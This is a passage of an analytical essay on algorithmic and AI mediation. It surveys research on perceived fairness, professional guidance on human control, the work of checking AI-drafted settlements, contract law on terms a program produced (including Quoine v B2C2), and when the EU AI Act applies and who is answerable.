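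Explaining the rules did not by itself make the division seem fairer. The matrix made it seem fairer to some people and less fair to others. Being able to adjust the result universally raised perceived fairness, because people could fit the division to circumstances the algorithm didn't know about. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review, describes what appears to be the same experiment and reports that perceived fairness fell when the explanation helped people see that the shares were uneven and rose when it helped them see that they were equal.

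This is not a good reason to hide the ledger, even for a designer who wants satisfied users. If the residents think less of the midnight package after seeing that they lose 60 points and the city loses 18, they have learned something they needed to know. None of these results shows whether people catch more bad terms when they have a matrix in front of them, which is what a mediator would most want to know.

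The finding on adjustment is encouraging, but the groups were cooperative, and people who like one another can hand back a lamp that somebody else needs. But at the port, the city and the company could use a round of joint adjustments to talk the residents out of the midnight limit. Group discussion isn't reliably fairer than an algorithm either. *Epistemic vs. Counterfactual Fairness in Allocation of Resources* (2022) cites an earlier study in which participants found Spliddit's division less fair than the one their group had discussed only a third of the time.

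*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) examines three safeguards separately. Explanations made people feel better informed, and being able to contest a decision made the procedure seem fairer, but the study found no evidence that human oversight affected perceptions of fairness. Participants' comments also showed a tension between understanding a decision and having too much information about it. Oversight could still prevent errors that the people affected would never learn of, but a designer shouldn't assume that a human supervisor can replace the parties' own chance to object.

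The main evidence against more review comes from a study by Zhu and colleagues, in which players reduced the gains from trade by editing the AI's offers. But that AI had the right preferences. A mediator's model of the residents is least reliable where they left a blank, where a language model reworded their conditions, or where one point decides the outcome, so it makes sense to concentrate human review there and on the largest losses. Residents who must approve fifty drainage clauses with equal care are more likely to miss the waiver.

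### What mediators and peace organisations ask for

Professional guidance mostly concerns who stays in charge. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, draws on a workshop that CSIS and the Doha Forum held with more than 45 mediators and technology experts. The participants' central concerns about adopting AI were trust, confidentiality and misrepresentation. The report recommends tools that the mediator controls, evaluations designed for mediation, training and operational rules. It suggests starting with a narrow pilot of a tool for simulating scenarios. The evaluations may be the most useful of these recommendations, because a model can score well on general benchmarks and still drop the word "if" from the residents' offer.

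CMI, the Martti Ahtisaari Peace Foundation in Finland, has published ten *Principles for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in peacemaking* for its own work. They restrict AI to supporting human decisions and leave responsibility with people at all times. They also call for informed consent and for clear communication about how a tool works, its limits and how it uses data. CMI treats AI output as one input among many and promises to stop using AI if it no longer serves peace. When it launched the principles in March, CMI (2026) said they were not a call to slow down and that it wanted more investment in AI for peace.

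The principles would rule out a program that imposed a ceasefire line. They are less useful to a delegation deciding whether to accept clause 14, because they don't describe how to check an individual term. The ledger and the repeated searches could fill that gap, but like the principles, they are still only proposals.

Wählisch and Kufus (2025), in *Leveraging AI in peace processes*, argue for combining AI with human facilitators. They draw on published research and their own experience at the United Nations and CMI, including digital consultations, rather than on a controlled comparison. In a 2020 consultation, hundreds of Yemeni civil society representatives gave anonymous views on a ceasefire and the political process, and the results informed the UN's mediation strategy. Software that summarises opinions can misrepresent people, but the mediators still have to write the terms themselves.

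Slaw's column is more specific about terms, and rates drafting settlements and making proposals as high-risk uses of AI. It says mediators should confirm all terms directly with the parties and, where appropriate, have the parties' lawyers review the text. It allows AI-generated proposals only as private preparation, and says mediators should not present them as neutral or fair. An algorithmic mediator that sends its package straight to the parties would break these rules. But the column approves of asking AI for a range of options for further discussion, so offering several packages might be acceptable even though a single recommendation would not be.

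The column also lists questions to ask about any AI analysis of a settlement. One is "What would change the assessment?", and the repeated searches could show this. Another is what non-monetary interests the analysis has missed, which only the parties can say.

These documents largely agree with one another. Wolters Kluwer's *The Ethics of the Co-Pilot*, a post by a member of a Brazilian committee that is drafting similar guidance, finds the same ideas in framework after framework, including human supervision, confidentiality and some form of disclosure. It adds that most of the frameworks address judges and arbitrators. A judge can review what a program suggests and then decide, but a mediator has no power to decide anything. If the program is itself the mediator, there may be no professional between it and the parties, and the parties become the only human supervisors. (Laws that require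 human oversight are a separate question.)

### The work of checking

These checks take someone's time. Ivy told Garcia Ayala and colleagues that drafting an agreement can take her up to seven hours in a complex case, and eight of the 21 mediators wanted AI to help with drafting. Such help saves time only if checking the draft takes less time than writing it. The researchers expect AI agents to create new work, because mediators would have to oversee them, defend them to the parties and sometimes challenge them.

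In one of their speculative designs, for example, a program listens to the talks and displays the zone in which the parties might agree. A lawyer who wants to obstruct the deal makes an extreme demand, and the program displays it as though it were a real constraint. The mediator can leave the demand there and let it distort the talks, or remove it and appear to take sides. The same could happen with fixed limits at the port, where a human mediator who doubted the city's claim about the terminal would have to challenge it openly.

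Automated checks for pressure are even weaker. A ledger can show that a spouse gave up the house but not that the spouse was afraid. Garcia Ayala and colleagues cite screening tools for intimate partner violence that detect as few as 30% of cases.

A checker who trusts the program may also stop checking. Practitioners at a workshop described in CMI's *AI in peacebuilding and mediation* (2025) listed over-reliance on algorithmic outputs among the main risks and proposed that people verify the outputs. Verification works only if people keep the skill to do it. Santa Clara University's *Presentation on AI and Mediation* (2026) quotes a mediator with 25 years of practice who gave up AI because handing over mental effort was "killing the skills that made me a mediator", and who was surprised by how quickly it happened. This is one person's impression, but it is plausible, since a mediator who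 no longer reads the documents closely is less likely to notice what the program left out. One easy precaution would be for the mediator to write down the three or four terms most likely to cause trouble before looking at the program's list.

Confidentiality limits how much the parties can check. A party that wants a second opinion may paste the draft into a public chatbot, but Solicitors Journal's *AI and online mediation reshape civil justice* warns that this could breach the confidentiality of the settlement. Removing the names may not be enough, because people in a small community or a specialised industry can often recognise a dispute from its facts, as Slaw points out. Probably only one port is in a dispute about this road, so those facts alone could identify it.

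The tests also leak information. If the program showed every party the full ledger, the city would learn that the terminal is worth 35 points to the company and could demand more for it next time. The program could show each party only its own column, but then the residents wouldn't know that the city gives up far less than they do. A human mediator or an independent auditor could hold the complete ledger if all the parties trust that person.

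Repeated searches also leak information, though less obviously. When the program reports that no deal is possible without the road, the residents learn something about the others' minimums. A party with unlimited searches can remove one term after another and gradually work out what everyone else will accept. The number of requests therefore needs a cap, though a low cap may stop a party before it finds the term that would hurt it.

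## Is a party bound by a term it never chose?

A mediator's package binds nobody until the parties accept it. The residents can refuse the midnight package without owing the company anything, even though their answers helped the program build it. If they sign, a court will normally hold them to every term, including a noise waiver nobody had asked them about, because contract law depends much more on what a party agreed to than on who thought of the term.

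Some parties authorise software to conclude the agreement for them, as users of Smartsettle ONE do with their secret bids. Nobody reads the final terms before they take effect, so any consent has to come from the earlier decision to let the program act.

### Getting out of a signed package

The rules on signed agreements differ between countries, but in English law and the systems descended from it, not having read a term is rarely an excuse. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), a café owner signed an order for a cigarette machine without reading the small print, which took away her remedies if the machine was faulty. The machine was faulty, but the English court held her to the form.

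She would have had a better case if the seller had misled her. A party that signs because of a false statement of fact can often cancel the contract for *misrepresentation*, but generally only if the other party made the statement or knew about it. In a mediation, the statement may come from the mediator. The mill's program displayed a score of 80 for a package worth 40 to the mill, and the department had nothing to do with that.

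Arguing that the wrong score was a mistake would not help the mill much either. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal considered a similar arrangement, in which B tells A a falsehood and A therefore accepts an offer from C, who knew nothing about it. The judges could not see how the falsehood would undo the contract between A and C. The mill would have a stronger case if the department had lied to the mediator and the program had passed the lie on.

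A *unilateral mistake*, which only one side makes, undoes a contract at common law only if the mistake concerns a term and the other side knows about it. The Singapore judges relied on *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), an English case about a settlement. A Statoil employee calculated what the other company owed for delays to a ship, but used the wrong date for the end of unloading. The other company's employee noticed and said nothing. The court upheld the settlement because the date was a reason for agreeing, not a term of the agreement.

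The residents have much the same problem with the waiver. If they read it and accept it because the program showed no loss, they know what it says and have only misjudged how much it harms them. If instead the summary on their screen limited work to midnight, the signed text allowed it all night, and the company had noticed, they would have made a mistake about a term. The law therefore gives a party more help when a language model rewords a clause than when an optimiser puts the wrong value on one, though the wrong value can do just as much harm.

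If nobody noticed the altered wording, a court may be able to correct the document (*rectification*) when there is good evidence of what the parties had agreed. Keeping the drafts is useful because they can provide that evidence. Singapore's courts can also set a contract aside when one party was mistaken and the other merely ought to have known it, but only if the other party also behaved unconscionably. English courts seem to doubt that they have this power.

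*Lack of authority* concerns the person who signed. Suppose the chair of a residents' association signs the port agreement for 300 households. If the households never empowered the chair to give up their noise claims, the waiver doesn't bind them, unless they made it look as if the chair had that power or they later approve the agreement. But if a mill manager has general authority to settle a dispute, a surprising clause in the settlement probably falls within that authority.

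A successful claim of mistake or misrepresentation usually undoes the whole agreement, so residents who escape the waiver may lose the midnight limit too. The confidentiality of mediation can also make it hard for them to prove in court what the program displayed.

### Agreements that software concludes

In 1999 the Uniform Law Commission approved the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that nearly every U.S. state has since enacted. It defines an *electronic agent* as, roughly, a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing what it does. Under section 14, the parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person was aware of the resulting terms. A mediator's program doesn't fit this section neatly, because it isn't the electronic agent of any one party.

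Under Section 10, an individual who makes an error when dealing with someone else's program can escape the result if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The individual must also report the error promptly and return anything received without having benefited from it. A mill manager who typed "4", thinking that the form asked for weeks, might qualify. The section would not cover a manager whose priorities the program had estimated wrongly, because that manager made no error.

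The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the newest international text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting, in July 2024 and later published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). The model law has no legal force until a country enacts it. The Commonwealth's own model law aims to help countries adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*.

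Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no person reviewed the steps that formed it. UNCITRAL's guide also applies this rule to programs that a third party operates, presumably including a mediator with power to bind the parties.

Article 7 attributes each action of a program to a person. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action is attributed to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". The guide suggests considering factors such as who deployed the program, who controlled its settings and who benefited. Nobody can avoid attribution merely because the result was unexpected. Attribution stops people from blaming the program as though it were a person, but it doesn't determine who is liable.

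If the parties at the port had agreed in advance to accept whatever package the program chose, their agreement would probably count as a procedure under Article 7, and the package would be the act of every party. Without such an agreement, the guide's factors support different answers. The mediator deployed and controlled the program, all the parties hoped to benefit from the package, and only the company benefits from the waiver.

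Article 8 comes closest to a rule on emergent concessions. When a program's action is attributed to one party, the other party cannot rely on it if the first could not reasonably have expected the action and the other knew or should have known that. During the drafting, participants described an unexpected action as one that would have led the first party to refuse the contract or insist on fundamentally different terms. UNCITRAL made the article optional because some participants feared that a special rule would interfere with national contract law.

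The waiver fits that description because it takes the residents below their reservation value. They could also argue that they had no reason to expect a clause on a subject the program never raised with them. It would be harder to establish what the company knew. If the company assumed the program had asked the residents about noise, it may have had no reason to think the waiver would surprise them.

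According to the guide, a party can also use Article 8 to deny that a contract contains just particular terms from an unexpected message. This would work much better for the waiver than for the road, because the rest of the deal depends on the road. But the parties can agree to exclude Article 8, and a platform's standard terms might do this without anyone noticing.

Businesses may soon have standard clauses for these questions. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains some drafted for the European Law Institute, which had not approved them as of the May 2026 version.

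### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

*Quoine v B2C2* shows how judges handled an automated contract that went badly wrong. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was its main market-maker, constantly posting offers to buy and sell so that others could trade. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that fetched prices from other exchanges, which stopped posting new offers. By 19 April few offers remained. The exchange's software calculated from the distorted prices that two customers who had borrowed Ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically placed orders to buy Ether for them at the best available price.

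B2C2, a trading firm, ran its own program on the exchange. The program normally based its prices on other traders' offers, but B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had given it a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin for one Ether so that it could keep running when there were too few offers to work from. The market price was about 0.04 Bitcoin. With the cheaper offers gone, the exchange matched the customers' orders with B2C2's. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 Ether for about 3,093 Bitcoin, compared with about 12 Bitcoin at the market price. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

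Quoine argued that the customers had made a unilateral mistake because they believed they were buying at close to the market price. The majority accepted that the customers believed this but classed it as an assumption about how the exchange would work. The price itself was not a mistake, since both programs had run exactly as programmed. As in the Statoil case, being wrong about the circumstances wasn't enough to establish a unilateral mistake.

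The majority then asked whether B2C2 would have known of the mistake if it had concerned a term. Two programs had made the contract around midnight. Both were *deterministic*, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so the judges examined the state of mind of the programmer, Boonen. They asked whether he had set the price with actual or constructive knowledge that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it, and whether he had meant to take advantage of such a mistake.

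The trial judge had found that Boonen mainly wanted to keep his program running and protect his firm, thought such trades unlikely, and didn't know about the fault at the exchange. His knowledge counted up to the moment of the contract, so he would have been at legal risk if he had discovered the fault on 18 April and left the program running to exploit it.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought the breakdown would have been obvious to any human. When Boonen saw the trades the next morning, he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". In Mance's view, a court could undo a contract if a reasonable person who knew the circumstances would have recognised a fundamental error, even if nobody saw it at the time. The majority replied that the parties had chosen to trade without a final check of the terms, and that judges shouldn't add one afterwards. That gives traders the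 certainty they need, but it also gives firms little reason to watch what their programs are doing.

Article 8 might have brought the result closer to Mance's, because it does not require a mistake about a term and covers what B2C2 should have known about the customers' expectations. But the exchange's rules made filled orders irreversible, and a court might read those rules as an agreement to exclude the article.

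### How far does this apply to a mediated package?

If people read and sign the package, the majority's approach to knowledge matters much less, because a court can look at what the company's managers knew when they signed instead of reconstructing what a programmer thought. The case is more relevant to a mediator that can bind the parties, though that situation also differs from the case in several ways.

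The judges tied their approach to deterministic programs. A mediator that starts from a random draft, or uses a language model, may produce different packages from the same answers, so its programmer's intentions are weaker evidence about any particular term. UNCITRAL considered a rule for inferring a party's state of mind from a program's design and the circumstances of its use, but left the question to judges.

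The programmer's position is also different. Boonen was a director of B2C2, so it made sense to treat his knowledge as the firm's, but a mediator's developer doesn't work for any of the parties. If the developer knows that the program treats blanks as zero and the company doesn't know this, it would be harsh to count the developer's knowledge against the company. It would be stranger still to count the mediator's own knowledge against the parties, because each would then be responsible for knowing secrets that the others had confided to the mediator.

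With three parties, undoing the contract may also hurt someone who did nothing wrong. If the company knew of the residents' mistake and the city didn't, the city could lose its terminal because of the company's silence. A dispute between one buyer and one seller gives no guidance on this.

*Software Solutions Partners* (2007), which the Singapore judges discussed, is closer in one respect, because a third party supplied the software. Insurers had set criteria in a program that brokers used to issue policies automatically, and the English court held that each policy bound the insurer before the insurer knew of it. A party that has set a range for every issue seems equally bound. A court could well go further and hold the mill to a four-month closure because the mill had authorised any package above a minimum score.

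### When does the EU AI Act apply?

Contract law deals with a bad term after the event, whereas the European Union's AI Act regulates the systems themselves. Its most extensive duties apply to *high-risk* systems. Point 8 of its Annex III includes systems that help judicial authorities to research and interpret facts and law, and to apply the law to the facts. It extends to systems intended "to be used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution". Recital 61, which DATUREX's *Recital 61* reproduces, limits this to cases where the outcome has legal effects for the parties. (A recital explains a law but is not itself a binding rule.)

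In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on classification. According to Aceris Law's *Who Bears Responsibility for AI in Arbitration?* (2026), the guidelines count mediation as alternative dispute resolution and set two conditions. The system must be intended for use by a dispute resolution body in proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties, and its purpose must be to help that body with the facts and the law. Consultation on the draft closed on 23 July.

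Mediation may meet the condition on legal effects, because a signed settlement is a contract. But the draft's main example is an arbitrator's award, which binds the parties even if they object, whereas a mediator's proposal alone does not bind them.

The condition on purpose probably excludes the port program, which works from the parties' points and does not use the law. A language model that read the parties' statements, predicted how a court would rule and drafted a settlement based on that prediction would be much more likely to qualify. Classification therefore depends on how closely the program's work resembles a judge's, and hardly at all on the size of the concessions it can produce. Some optimisers may not count as AI, since the recitals exclude programs that only execute rules people wrote.

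The European Commission has published examples, but those on dispute resolution all concern courts. Software that drafts judgments is high-risk, as is software that selects precedents for the facts of a case and suggests how they apply. Software that only transcribes hearings or searches the evidence without evaluating it is not high-risk. A system that falls within point 8 can still avoid that classification if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only improves the style of something a person has written. The Commission assesses combined functions together, so a developer can't avoid the classification by splitting a drafting system into modules that each look harmless.

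Article 12 requires a high-risk system to log events automatically, and Article 14 requires it to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too readily, override its output and stop it. These powers are useful, but they belong to whoever runs the system, not to the residents. Article 12 also doesn't require the logs to record which party conceded what, so they would not replace a concession ledger.

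As of October 2026, these duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI in regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028. Older copies of the Act may give outdated dates. For example, *CHAPTER III*, from the law firm Hannes Snellman's online edition, gives 2 August 2027 for Article 6(1), which covers those products.

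### Who could be answerable?

The AI Act divides its main duties between the *provider*, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, who uses it professionally. If a mediation centre bought the port program from a software company, the company would be the provider and the centre would be the deployer. The table shows what each participant might have to answer for if the noise waiver turned out badly.

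| Who | Possible basis | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The residents | They signed, or authorised the program to bind them | They bear the loss unless contract law releases them |
| The company | It knew that the waiver would surprise the residents | Proving what it knew |
| The mediator or centre (deployer) | A careless or misleading account of the package; AI Act duties if the system is high-risk | Disclaimers, and legal immunity in some places |
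| The software company (provider) | A defective program; AI Act duties if the system is high-risk | The residents may have no contract with it |

The Model Law leaves claims against the people who design or operate a program to other law. The AI Act has no provision that invalidates a settlement because the system behind it broke the rules, so national contract law would determine whether the settlement is valid.

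Who should carry the duties is already in dispute. In July 2026 sixteen arbitral institutions, including the International Chamber of Commerce and the London Court of International Arbitration, objected to the Commission's draft. Aceris Law reports their argument that responsibility should rest with the tribunals that decide cases, because institutions only administer them. This makes sense for arbitration, but in mediation the parties decide, so the same reasoning would place responsibility on the people the safeguards should protect. A centre that chooses and configures the program seems a better candidate, even though it doesn't decide the outcome.

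A mediator who discovers the waiver a week after the signing can't simply delete it. Quoine tried to correct its error by reversing the trades, and the court found it in breach of its contract with B2C2. Quoine had posted a notice on its website that it might cancel trades at "aberrant" prices, but the judges held that the notice had never become part of the contract. The mediator would have to tell the parties and ask all three to agree to an amendment, unless they had already agreed on a way to correct errors.
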